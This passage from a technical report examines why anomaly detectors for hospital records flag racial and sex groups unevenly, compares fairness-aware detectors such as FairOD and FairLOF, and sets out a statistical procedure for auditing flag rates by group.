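- For obscured membership, they relabelled 5% to 40% of B's records as A and gave some of their variables values typical of A. This imitates people who hide their background, but it also resembles a category such as "Asian" that combines several distinct populations.

The detectors were the local outlier factor, an isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD, Shekhar and colleagues' fairness-aware autoencoder. Each flagged as many records as there were true outliers. The researchers used the true labels to find the best settings for every detector except the isolation forest, which kept its defaults. A hospital without labels could not tune its detectors this way, so they might perform worse.

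Ding and colleagues plotted the gaps between groups without tabulating them, so the table shows only their direction and rough strength.

| Bias planted in group B | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer records | Fewer flags for B | Many more flags for B | More flags for B | Almost no gap |
| Fewer true outliers | Too many flags for B's base rate | Too many for B's base rate | Too many for B's base rate | Too many for B's base rate |
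| More spread, clustered outliers | Little effect | Slightly more false flags for B | Little effect | Little effect |
| More spread, scattered outliers | More false flags for B | More false flags for B | More false flags for B | More false flags for B |
| Obscured membership | Far more false flags for B | Slightly more false flags for B | More false flags for B | More false flags for B, though flag rates are closer |

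Shifting B's average had no effect on any detector.

### Why detectors disagree about a small group

Deleting records from B leaves the rest further apart. The local outlier factor then flags B less, because it compares each record with its own surroundings. Ding and colleagues derive the expected score of a record in a cluster of m outliers, which simplifies to

score = m/k + (1 − m/k) × Δ/c

where k is the number of neighbours the detector considers, Δ is the distance between the outliers and the group's ordinary records, and c is the usual distance between neighbours. A score of 1 is ordinary. Suppose k is 240, m is 100 and Δ is 6. If neighbours are 2 apart, an outlier scores 2.17. If they are 3 apart, it scores 1.58, and if they are 6 apart, it scores 1 and disappears among the ordinary records. B's outliers therefore escape, and since the number of flags is fixed, more of them fall on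 sound records in A.

An isolation forest does not adjust for how spread out nearby records are. It cuts the range of a variable at random, so the chance of separating two records is proportional to the distance between them. If the range is 20, a cut separates records 1 unit apart 5% of the time and records 2 units apart 10% of the time. B's records are more thinly spread, so they end up alone after fewer cuts, whether or not they are outliers. Unequal group size also reduced the isolation forest's overall accuracy more than it reduced the other detectors' accuracy.

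The autoencoder flags the smaller group more for a different reason. Training minimises the total reconstruction error, and a group with few records contributes little to that total, so the network learns to reconstruct that group's records less well. The chest X-ray detectors showed the same pattern.

These results depend on an unrealistically wide separation between the simulated groups. On each of the five variables that differed by group, the averages of A and B were 15 standard deviations apart, so the groups formed completely separate clusters, whereas patients of different races overlap on almost every measurement. Even after the largest deletion, B had about 200 records left, more than the 154 neighbours the local outlier factor used, so an ordinary record in B could still have all its neighbours in B.

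Deepak P and Abraham predict the opposite result for this detector when groups are partly mixed. In their example, a dataset is 75% male and the distance measure tends to place people of the same sex closer together. An unusual man has mostly male neighbours, who are close to him. An unusual woman also has many male neighbours, because there are more men, but they are further from her, so she gets a higher score than an equally unusual man. Both predictions can be right, because the first concerns a group with its own cluster and the second concerns a group scattered among the majority. The intensive care tests suggest that racial groups are scattered, which makes the second prediction more relevant to patient records.

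### Noisy measurements and hidden subgroups

Extra spread in group B's values caused little trouble when outliers were clustered, because the outliers still stood apart as a group. When outliers were scattered, group B's ordinary records reached the same extreme values as real outliers. All four detectors then falsely flagged more of group B's records, and their overall accuracy fell. The typing mistakes that a cleaning program is meant to catch in hospital records are probably closer to scattered outliers.

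Obscured membership had its strongest effect on the local outlier factor, which flagged nobody in A past a certain level of relabelling. A relabelled record could have any mixture of A-like and B-like values on five variables, which allows 30 combinations between pure A and pure B. At the highest setting, about 400 records were relabelled, and they would form clusters of about 13 if spread evenly over those combinations. A detector that compares each record with its 240 nearest neighbours has to search far outside such a cluster, so it treats every member as isolated.

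With scattered outliers, the best setting used only 10 or 20 neighbours, and the detector's accuracy fell less. A hospital that sets the number of neighbours above the number of patients in a distinct subgroup may therefore flag most of that subgroup, even if the broader racial category contains thousands of people.

The isolation forest performed better because it splits the data on one variable at a time, so it could still separate real outliers using the variables that distinguished them, regardless of the other variables' values.

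Ding and colleagues argue that biased data are not the only cause of unfair flags. Groups can naturally differ in spread, in base rate or in how many subgroups they contain, and a detector reacts to these differences as it does to biased data. They tested this for base rates by giving the groups different shares of outliers from the start, and the results resembled those from deleting group B's outliers. If they are right, a hospital could correct every error in its records and still flag one group more often. The simulation supports this possibility but cannot show how often it happens, because they deliberately used no real data. When researchers ran an isolation forest on real census and credit records, the gaps between groups had no consistent direction.

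### Flagging what is hard to compress

*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* starts with real photographs of faces and the flags that detectors gave them. Its central idea is that deep detectors flag whatever they cannot compress. An autoencoder compresses images directly. Another detector, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map every image close to one central point and scores each image by its distance from that point. In both cases, an image that shares few features with the rest is hard to fit.

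The paper proposes three reasons why a group's images might be hard to compress:

- The group is rare, so the network spends its limited capacity on more common features.
- Its images vary in ways that have nothing to do with the purpose of the detector, such as different styles of hat.
- Its labels are wrong, so people who belong elsewhere are counted as members.

The study used about 50,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA and 13,000 pictures of public figures from Labeled Faces in the Wild. For each of 111 labels, including race, sex, hair and clothing, it compared the flag rates of people with and without the label. It divided the larger rate by the smaller, so the ratio cannot fall below 1 and does not show which group was flagged more. Over 70% of the ratios were below 1.2. The largest was 5.0, for hats in CelebA under Deep SVDD.

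The table gives the results for race and sex in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The error ratio compares average reconstruction errors in the same way.

| Group compared with everyone else | Flag-rate ratio, autoencoder | Error ratio, autoencoder | Flag-rate ratio, Deep SVDD | Error ratio, Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Asian | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| White | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
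| Men | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.09 |

These figures fit the compression account poorly. Under Deep SVDD, the average errors for Black people and others differed by only 3%, but their flag rates differed by 35%. Even for the autoencoder, whose score is the reconstruction error, a 1% difference in average error for White people came with a 13% difference in flag rates, because flags depend on the largest errors rather than the average.

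Across all the labels, difficulty of compression had the strongest correlation with uneven flagging, and rarity had the weakest. The researchers had expected the other three properties to act by making images harder to compress, but the results did not support this. They then built a model that used, for each label, whichever of the four properties best explained its ratio. Choosing the properties after seeing the results would make the model fit well even if some were irrelevant. To check for this, the researchers generated 10,000 sets of random values with the same individual correlations. None fitted the autoencoder results as well as the real properties did, and only five did so for Deep SVDD. The fit was therefore probably not due to chance, but correlation does not show that any of the properties caused the flags.

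For patient records, the compression idea applies to autoencoders but not to isolation forests or the local outlier factor, which do not compress data. A plausible example of irrelevant variation in these records is how often staff take measurements. This frequency can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to whether a record is sound, and a detector may respond to it as it responds to hats.

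If a detector never receives race as an input, wrong race labels don't affect its scores, but they do change the measured gap in flag rates. Suppose clerks at the invented hospital, with its 8,000 White and 2,000 Black patients, had recorded 400 of the White patients as Black. If those patients were flagged at the usual White rate of 4.5%, the apparent Black rate would fall from 7% to 6.6%, and the gap would look smaller than it is.

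In the study, flagging was also more uneven in CelebA (average ratio 1.4) than in the more varied Labeled Faces in the Wild (1.13). The researchers suggest that a detector trained on a narrow dataset learns a narrow definition of normal. A detector trained on data from one specialised hospital unit could have the same problem when used on patients from elsewhere.

### How FairOD is trained

FairOD changes what an autoencoder tries to achieve in training, so that its scores depend less on group membership. It minimises a total penalty with three parts:

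total = α × reconstruction + (1 − α) × parity + γ × ranking

The settings α and γ decide how much each part counts. Training proceeds as follows.

1. Developers train an ordinary autoencoder and store its score for every record.
2. They train a second autoencoder, whose reconstruction penalty is the sum of squared differences between the original records and the rebuilt ones.
3. The parity penalty is the absolute correlation between the new scores and group membership. It is zero when both groups have the same average score.
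4. The ranking penalty compares the order of the new scores with the order of the stored ones, separately within each group.
5. Developers repeat the training with several values of α and γ, then keep the version that best combines equal flag rates with the original order. This needs no labels of true outliers.

The ranking penalty relies on a measure from search engines that gives most weight to the top of a list. For each group, it adds up

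(2^b − 1) / log₂(1 + r)

where b is a record's stored score and r its new rank. Dividing the sum by its highest possible value gives 1 for a perfect match, and the penalty is 1 minus that figure. Suppose three records have stored scores of 3, 2 and 1. Keeping their order gives 7 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 9.39, the highest possible sum. Swapping the first two gives 7.92 and a penalty of 0.16, while swapping the last two gives 9.13 and a penalty of only 0.03. Ranks change in jumps, which makes them unsuitable for training a neural network, so Shekhar and colleagues replace them with a smooth approximation.

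After training, FairOD scores new patients without using their group labels. It can handle both race and sex by adding a parity penalty for each, but that does not protect groups defined by both, such as Black women. Shekhar and colleagues avoid treating each combination as its own group because many would be too small for stable training.

Equalizing average scores with the parity penalty also does not guarantee equal flag rates, because one group's scores may be more spread out.

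### What fairness-aware detectors gained and lost

Shekhar and colleagues compared FairOD with an ordinary autoencoder on six datasets, none of them medical. The table shows four of them, with the majority's figure first in each pair.

| Data and groups | Flag rates, ordinary | Flag rates, FairOD | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated groups | 2.6%, 12.8% | 5.0%, 5.0% | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.96 |
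| Census records: men, women | 3.6%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Tweets: mainstream, African-American dialect | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Credit records: over 25, up to 25 | 4.5%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.74, 0.75 |

Group size can have a large effect on how often a detector flags each group. In the simulated data, 5% of each group were true outliers, but the ordinary detector flagged the smaller group almost five times as often. FairOD removed that gap and nearly closed the one in the tweet data. It barely reduced the gap in the credit records, although Shekhar and colleagues describe its parity as consistent across datasets.

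Overall, detection worsened only slightly. In the simulated data, average precision, which summarises how many of the top-ranked records are true outliers, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for the majority but rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for the minority. The tweet results are less encouraging than they look, because an AUROC of 0.57 means that neither detector was much better than guessing at finding abusive tweets. FairOD therefore mainly distributed unreliable flags more evenly.

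Hiding group membership more aggressively can make detection much worse. One method in the comparison, ARL, trains a network to remove all information about group membership from the data before detection. On the simulated records, it brought the flag rates to 5.2% and 4.0%, but its AUROC for the minority fell to 0.56.

Deepak P and Abraham adapted the local outlier factor into a detector called FairLOF. It shortens the k-distance, the distance from a record to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is used to measure how crowded an area is. The reduction is proportional to the share of the record's neighbours from other groups, multiplied by its own group's share of the data. If a minority makes up 10% of the data and 60% of a minority patient's neighbours are from other groups, the product is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. For a majority patient with 2% of neighbours from other groups, it is 0.9 × 0.02 =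 0.018, so the minority patient gets the larger reduction. A further factor increases the reduction if the ordinary detector flagged the groups very unevenly.

If the groups are thoroughly mixed, however, the correction treats them alike. Other groups would make up 90% of a minority patient's neighbours and 10% of a majority patient's, and both products would be 0.09. Deepak P and Abraham report large gains in fairness, sometimes with only a slight loss of detection quality. Unlike FairOD, their method requires a patient's group to calculate the score.

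### Can equal flag rates hide true outliers?

A detector can reach equal flag rates by flagging the wrong people. FairOD uses a ranking penalty to address this, and there is evidence that it helps. Without the penalty, the detector's AUROC on tweets in African-American dialect fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, and its flag rates were 3.3% and 11.7%.

But the ranking penalty cannot help when one group really has more outliers. In Ding and colleagues' most extreme test of missing outliers, group A had 100 outliers among 1,000 records and group B had 20 among 920. If a detector flagged 120 records at equal rates, about 63 would be in A and 57 in B. Even if it ranked every record perfectly, it would miss 37 outliers in A and falsely flag 37 records in B. Shekhar and colleagues selected the data for their experiments so that 5% of each group were outliers, which avoided this conflict. Their results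 therefore show that FairOD works where equal flag rates are appropriate, but do not test it where they are inappropriate.

FairOD handled unequal group size well, which it was designed to do, but it had limits under the other planted biases. When group membership was obscured, it kept the groups' flag rates and true-flag rates closer together than the other detectors did, but group B still had more false flags and lower precision. With noisy measurements and scattered outliers, it treated group B unfairly and also became less accurate. These findings come partly from Akoglu, who helped develop FairOD.

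Ding and colleagues suggest separate thresholds or detectors for each group as alternatives. Both require knowing the patient's race or sex at the time of the decision, and neither protects a small subgroup inside a broad category.

### Is more data enough?

Adding records from an under-represented group should help if its small size is the cause, as in the earlier blood test example. But the noisy-measurement and obscured-membership tests began with 1,000 records in each group, and the detectors still treated group B unfairly, so balance alone did not prevent those gaps.

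A calculation shows why extra spread is harder to fix. Suppose two groups have the same average, but the minority's standard deviation is 1.2 and the majority's is 1. A detector flags any record more than two overall standard deviations from the mean.

| Minority share of the data | Majority flag rate | Minority flag rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 9.2% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.7% | 6.6% | 2.4 |

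More minority records widen the detector's idea of normal, which lowers both rates, but the majority benefits more and the ratio gets worse.

Real hospitals often have to get the extra records from somewhere else, which adds a further difficulty. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with 12 eICU hospitals and three types of admission in MIMIC-IV. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one source, added up to 1,000 from the same source or another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital and did not flag atypical records.

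At one eICU hospital, adding patients from any source made predictions more accurate for White and Black patients but almost always less accurate for patients recorded as "other". Across the hospitals, raising a group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy for that group. Neither adding only patients from the target group nor adding data from the hospital with the most similar patients reliably helped.

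Some of this inconsistency may be noise. In MIMIC-IV, adding 1,000 more emergency patients to a model for emergency patients lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point for Black patients and raised it by 0.8 points for White patients. A test set of 400 emergency patients would contain only about 40 Black patients, so a single changed prediction would move their accuracy by 2.5 points. Tan and colleagues report a fall of 4.2 points for Black patients in urgent admissions, but that category had only 17 Black patients. The study is good evidence that a hospital cannot rely on simply adding patients to improve accuracy, but it does little to show that doing so has no average benefit.

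Mean discrepancy did track accuracy. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have an outcome and the share that has it. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 4%, the discrepancy is 6 points and accuracy cannot exceed 94%, so part of the relationship is arithmetic. The relationship still suggests adding data that correct a model's over- or underestimate for a group, rather than data that only enlarge the group.

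Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of source. For Black patients in eICU, adding the best hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, and adding the worst lowered it by an average of 4.1. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of careful selection, because Tan and colleagues identified the best source from its results. Adjusting the predicted risks afterwards with isotonic regression helped less than choosing a better source, although it often helped when combined with a good choice.

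None of these studies measured how the number of flags changes when patients are added to a hospital detector's reference data. Adding records from another hospital might make a minority group look less unusual to the detector, but those records would also reflect that hospital's testing and recording habits. If those habits split the group into separate clusters, as in the obscured-membership simulation, some members could receive more false flags than before.

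## How to audit a flagging system

A hospital that runs a detector already has most of what it needs to measure uneven flagging: a score for each record, a threshold, and administrative entries for race and sex. The closest published example is *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), which reports an audit of two models at Stanford. Those models identify patients who may die within a year, rather than atypical records, so that clinicians can discuss the patients' wishes for care. Several of the steps below draw on what went well and badly in that audit.

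### A procedure for one hospital

1. Write down what a flag triggers, and choose the main measure to match before anyone sees results. This is the false-flag rate if the software withholds predictions or deletes records, and the true-flag rate if staff review them. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, also derives its measure from the decision that a model supports.
2. Fix the groups, including combinations of race and sex. Decide how to merge small categories and which entry to use when a patient's recorded race changes.
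3. Log every score, threshold and software version from the first day, for unflagged records too. The Stanford team could not retrieve one model's past daily scores. For cancer inpatients, they had to compare scores from a single day in June 2021 with doctors' judgements from August 2021 to March 2022.
4. Compute each group's rates at the threshold in use, and at thresholds that would flag half and twice as many records. Comparing AUROCs within each group is not enough, as the chest X-ray models showed.
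5. Have clinicians review flagged and unflagged records without seeing race or sex.
6. Refit the detector on balanced reference data and score the same patients again.
7. Follow what happens to patients with and without flags in each group, and repeat the audit on a fixed schedule.

The last three steps take the most work.

### Reviewing records

At the invented hospital, clinicians read all 10,000 records, but they could have estimated each group's false-flag rate by reading only the 500 flagged ones. They would have found 180 mistaken flags on White patients and 65 on Black patients. Dividing these by the 8,000 White and 2,000 Black patients gives 2.25% and 3.25%, close to the correct figures of 2.3% and 3.4% because nearly every record is sound.

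Estimating the true-flag rate takes far more chart review, because clinicians have to find the atypical records that the detector missed. Only 25 of the 1,860 unflagged records from Black patients are truly atypical, so a random sample of 300 would contain about four. Clinicians would probably find more by reading a larger share of the records just below the threshold. The analysis then has to weight each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. If clinicians read half of the records near the threshold and a tenth of the others, each record they read near the threshold counts as two, and each of the others counts as ten.

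Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged records in random order, without race, sex or the detector's decision. Sex is hard to hide when a record includes a pregnancy test, so the hospital could check the blinding by asking reviewers afterwards to guess each patient's race and sex. At Stanford, clinicians could see one model's flag in the record system, and a doctor who supplied labels occasionally looked at it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured the model.

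Audits in three departments took an average of 115 person-hours each, spread over 8 to 10 months. Clinicians spent about 7 hours answering just one short question, whether they would be surprised if the patient died within one or two years. In the departments that gave clinicians chocolate to encourage them to answer, arranging the gifts took about 24 hours. Checking a record for errors takes longer than answering that question. At five minutes each, checking 500 flagged and 600 unflagged records would take about 92 hours.

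### Refitting the detector and following outcomes

To test whether the reference data cause a gap, the hospital can train one detector on its usual mix of patients and another on equal numbers from each group. The two training sets should be the same size, because size alone can affect the scores. Both detectors should score the same patients, none of whom appeared in either training set. Each detector needs its own threshold, set so that it flags 5% of patients overall. If the gap shrinks with balanced data, the mix of patients was part of the cause. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be differences in the groups' values, in how much those values vary, or in the care the groups receive. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much of any change is noise.

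Balancing the training data may narrow a gap between groups without closing it. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) retrained the final layers of a MIMIC-IV mortality model on equal numbers of patients from every combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. The typical false-positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare and from about 23% to 18% for those on Medicaid, so the gap narrowed from 8 percentage points to 5. These were false predictions of death, and the effect may differ in size for atypicality flags.

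The outcomes a hospital should track depend on how it uses flags. If flags lead to review, it should record how long each record waits and whether staff correct anything. If they lead to abstention, it should compare times to treatment and test the accuracy of the withheld predictions. If they lead to deletion, it should measure the next model's accuracy for each group.

The hospital should also track flag rates over time. A CUSUM chart adds up each month's departure from an expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so it can detect a small change that persists. In *KAISEN*'s tests on synthetic patients, however, missed changes and false alarms depended far more on which patients were in the sample than on the disease. The hospital should therefore repeat the full comparison after an alarm, and treat the absence of alarms as weak evidence that nothing has changed.

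### How many patients an audit needs

For two groups of equal size with flag rates p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 5% and 7%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200.

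| Flag rates to tell apart | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.4% | 11,600 |

The second and fourth rows have the same ratio, 1.4, but the rarer flags require five times as many patients.

A large majority group reduces the number of minority patients needed, but only to a point. To tell 5% from 7%, a hospital with unlimited White patients would still need about 1,280 Black patients. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) evaluates a MIMIC-IV model on 41,364 records from White patients and 1,966 from Asian patients. With that many White records, about 1,300 Asian records would be enough if each came from a different patient, rather than the standard 2,200. MIMIC-IV's 481 American Indian or Alaska Native patients would be too few.

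A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". At the invented hospital, 360 of 8,000 White patients and 140 of 2,000 Black patients got a flag. The 95% interval for the difference of 2.5 points runs from 1.3 to 3.7 points. For the ratio, the usual method works with logarithms:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/140 − 1/2000 + 1/360 − 1/8000)

Converting back gives a ratio of 1.56 with an interval from 1.29 to 1.88. The hospital can be fairly sure that its detector flags Black patients more often, but it can't tell whether the excess is closer to 30% or 90%.

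Small groups need particular care. In Stanford's cancer wards, one model identified 28 of the 105 patients whose deaths within a year would not have surprised their doctors, but none of the 13 Hispanic men among them whose recorded race was "other". Lu and colleagues calculated intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. Resampling 13 misses can only produce misses, so their interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from 0% to 23%. Its upper end is only just below the overall rate of 27%, and the team compared dozens of groups, so the gap could be due to chance. The model may also not be at fault, since the doctors may have overestimated these men's risk.

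### Patients who appear more than once

The formulas above assume that each record comes from a different person. A patient with an unusual body or a rare disease may get a flag at every stay, so repeated stays contain less information than the same number of new patients. If every patient has m stays and the correlation between one patient's flags is ρ, the required number of stays grows by a factor of

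1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each patient has three stays and the correlation between stays from the same patient is 0.5, an audit needs twice as many stays as it would if the stays were independent. The effect is larger for a system that scores patients every hour. If 2,200 patients have 24 hourly scores each and the correlation between a patient's scores is 0.3, the 52,800 scores provide only as much information as about 6,700 independent scores.

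Keeping one stay per patient avoids this problem but changes what the audit measures. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) found that Black patients in MIMIC-IV were more likely than comparable White patients to return to intensive care, so an audit of first stays alone would leave out more of their later flags than of White patients'. A better method is to keep every stay and bootstrap by patient, so that all of a patient's stays enter or leave a sample together.

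### Testing many groups

Five racial categories and two sexes make ten groups. If no group differed and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, distinguishing a flagging rate of 5% from one of 7% at this stricter threshold would take about 3,750 patients per group instead of 2,200.

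Cherian and Candès (2023) argue in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that wrongly reporting a disparity does less harm than wrongly certifying that a group is treated well. When searching for disparities, they therefore limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported groups that are reported in error.

1. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as 1 point above the hospital's overall flag rate.
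2. The auditor draws many bootstrap samples and recalculates each group's excess over the overall rate. The spread of these results gives a standard error, s.
3. Each group gets a p-value of 1 − Φ((excess − tolerance)/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier.
4. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most 0.10 × k/m, and reports the first k groups. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit.

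Black patients at the invented hospital have a flag rate 2 points above the overall rate of 5%, with a standard error of about 0.49 points. The p-value for an excess of more than 1 point is therefore 0.02. Suppose an audit of ten groups produced p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.018 and 0.024, and six above 0.10. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the auditor would report all four. With a Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level, the auditor would report only the first two.

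The proof holds for overlapping groups, such as "women" and "Black women", if the outcome is yes or no, as a flag is. It assumes that the auditor knows the overall rate. Cherian and Candès expect the method to work when the auditor has to estimate that rate, and in their simulations the share of false reports stayed well below the limit. The theory also assumes that records are independent, so a hospital should again resample whole patients.

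One audit applied the method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, using records of 6,781 people and every combination of race, sex and age group. Nearly every group under 25 had a false-positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. An audit by race alone would have missed that the problem affected young defendants in general.

A group that is not on the list may still have a large gap that the audit was too small to detect. To certify that a gap is small, Cherian and Candès calculate limits that hold for all groups at once with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. These limits are wide for small groups, so a hospital often cannot certify that their gaps are small. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers a test for whether a group falls outside an acceptable range. This test suits flags that lead to review, because too few flags can leave errors uncorrected.

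### Race and sex together

The invented hospital's 500 flags could divide by race and sex like this:

| | Patients | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | 240 | 6% |
| White women | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
| Black men | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Black women | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

Men have a higher flag rate than women when compared by sex alone (5.8% against 4.2%). But when patients are compared by both race and sex, Black women have the highest rate, and Black men have a lower rate than White men.

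Correcting a detector for one attribute at a time can make it treat more combinations of attributes unfairly. In Davidson and Ravi's *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs* (2025), a detector for celebrity photographs was trained to treat each of many labelled attributes fairly. It treated 48% of two-way combinations unfairly, compared with 39% for the ordinary version, and 64% of three-way combinations, compared with 49%. The attributes included eyeglasses as well as race and sex, so these percentages do not predict what would happen in a hospital.

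Every extra attribute makes the groups smaller. Al Noman and colleagues divided 4,400 test stays in MIMIC-IV into 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. Half had fewer than 46 patients, and at a flag rate of 5% such a group would have about two flags. Even their larger groups had few deaths. The model identified 17 of the 18 Black women on Medicare who died, but only two of the five Black women with "other" insurance who died. The Wilson intervals are 74–99% and 12–77%, so the true difference could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

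Their false positive results are based on more patients. Among patients of "other" ethnicity, the overall false positive rate was 28%, but it ranged from 21% to 37% across four combinations of sex and insurance, each with 117 to 207 patients. An audit of flags should start with race and sex, and add insurance or age only where the groups stay large enough.

### Coarse and missing race categories

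A broad category can hide a gap in the same way. If 500 patients with a flag rate of 4% and 500 with a rate of 10% share the label "Asian", the audit shows a single rate of 7%. Merging categories is sometimes unavoidable, but the hospital should keep the detailed labels so that it can audit the groups separately when it has more data.

Auditors can also make better use of existing records. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) went back to the records behind a set of heart scans from a Boston hospital and found that patients previously listed as "other" were mostly Asian or had no specified race. For scans linked to MIMIC-IV, they resolved conflicting entries by using each patient's most frequent one, and they could report narrower groups, such as "Chinese". But more detail cannot make up for too few patients. With only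 27 scans from Black patients, the interval for one model's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

Even a small share of missing race entries can make a result very uncertain. Suppose the invented hospital, which calculated a flag-rate ratio of 1.56 from complete records, has another 500 patients with no recorded race, about 5% of the total, and 50 of them were flagged. If those 50 were all White and the other 450 all Black, the ratio would be 1.12. If the 50 were all Black and the 450 all White, it would be 2.18. Both cases are extreme, but they show how far the missing entries could move the ratio. An audit should report this range and the flag rate of patients with no recorded race.

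### Crude and adjusted gaps

A crude gap is the difference between whole groups, while an adjusted gap is the difference between members of those groups who are alike in some other way. The two can differ considerably in intensive care. In MIMIC-IV, Plečko and colleagues found a median age of 60 for Black patients and 67 for White patients. Medical rather than surgical admissions made up 75% of Black patients' stays and 60% of White patients'.

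Suppose the invented hospital has the same mix of admissions, and its detector flags medical patients more often than surgical ones.

| Admission type | White patients | White flag rate | Black patients | Black flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 4,800 | 6.5% | 1,500 | 8.6% |
| Surgical | 3,200 | 1.5% | 500 | 2.2% |
| All | 8,000 | 4.5% | 2,000 | 7.0% |

To adjust for admission type, the auditor weights Black patients' flag rates by White patients' mix of admission types: 0.6 × 8.6% + 0.4 × 2.2% = 6.0%. The gap shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5, and the ratio falls from 1.56 to 1.34.

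The missing point may have an innocent explanation. A detector could flag more medical patients, whatever their race, because they arrive with many different illnesses, whereas patients recovering from the same operation have similar records. The hospital could then compare medical patients only with other medical patients.

But adjusting for admission type may also hide unequal care. If Black patients have less access to family doctors and planned surgery, more of them will reach intensive care as medical emergencies. Unequal care then leads to more flags partly through admission type, and the adjustment removes that part from the result even though the detector still flags the same 140 Black patients.

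Plečko and colleagues treat age and sex as confounders, variables associated with race but not necessarily caused by it. They treat admission type, chronic illness and severity as mediators, through which unequal conditions can affect a patient's outcome. White patients' death rate in MIMIC-IV was 0.8 points higher than Black patients'. The researchers divide this into three parts:

0.8 = 1.1 (age and sex) − 1.3 (mediators) + 1.0 (remaining difference)

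A small crude gap can therefore combine larger effects in opposite directions, and the same could be true of flag rates.

They suspect that poor access to primary care sends minority patients to intensive care with preventable conditions. Their best evidence comes from Australia, where they could compare admissions with the whole population. Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. They had no equivalent data for Boston. They also suggest that worse chronic health and poor access to care may explain why minority patients are younger at admission, so even adjusting for age is not purely neutral.

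An audit report should give the crude gap first, because it shows how many patients are affected. It can then give gaps adjusted for age, admission type and hospital, one at a time, to help find the cause. The auditor should choose these variables in advance and avoid adjusting for the detector's own inputs. If race is not an input, two patients with identical inputs always get the same score, so adjusting for every input would reduce any gap to zero, even if it harmed many patients.

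### Existing audits and tools

Software for much of this work already exists. *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool for auditing early-warning systems in intensive care, such as alarms for organ failure. The tool compares error rates between any groups the user defines, and how long before the event each group's first correct alarm came. It also looks for possible causes of disparities, including differences in missing data.

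However, the tool's test for differences between groups is unreliable. The tool draws 100 bootstrap samples, calculates each group's result in each sample, and applies the Mann–Whitney test to the two sets of results, with a Bonferroni correction. That test treats the bootstrap results as if they were 100 new observations, so it can find a significant difference when the patient data provide no evidence of one. For example, if the flag rates in two groups of 2,000 patients are 5.0% and 5.3%, an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.67, but the Mann–Whitney test on 100 bootstrap results per group would typically give one below 0.001. A hospital could instead use the tool's bootstrap results to calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

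| | FAMEWS | Stanford audit | MIMIC-IV evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hoche and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Al Noman and colleagues |
| What it examines | Early-warning alarms | Predicted deaths within a year | Predicted deaths in intensive care |
| Groups | Chosen by the user | Age, sex, race, and race with sex | Ethnicity, sex and insurance combined |
| Main strength | Timing of alarms and missing data | Judgements from practising clinicians | Counts and intervals for small groups |
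| Needed to cover flags | Labels for truly atypical records, and a measure of flag rate | Stored atypicality scores, and a review of records for errors | A detector, and intervals for flag rates |

The Stanford audit is the best starting point for a hospital, because carrying it out meant solving practical problems of access, staff time and record quality. It was too small to copy directly, with 114 to 338 patients or stays in each analysis. All ten clinicians and programme leaders who answered a survey about the results said that performance by subgroup would affect their decision to use a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to regular audits.

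### What the law requires

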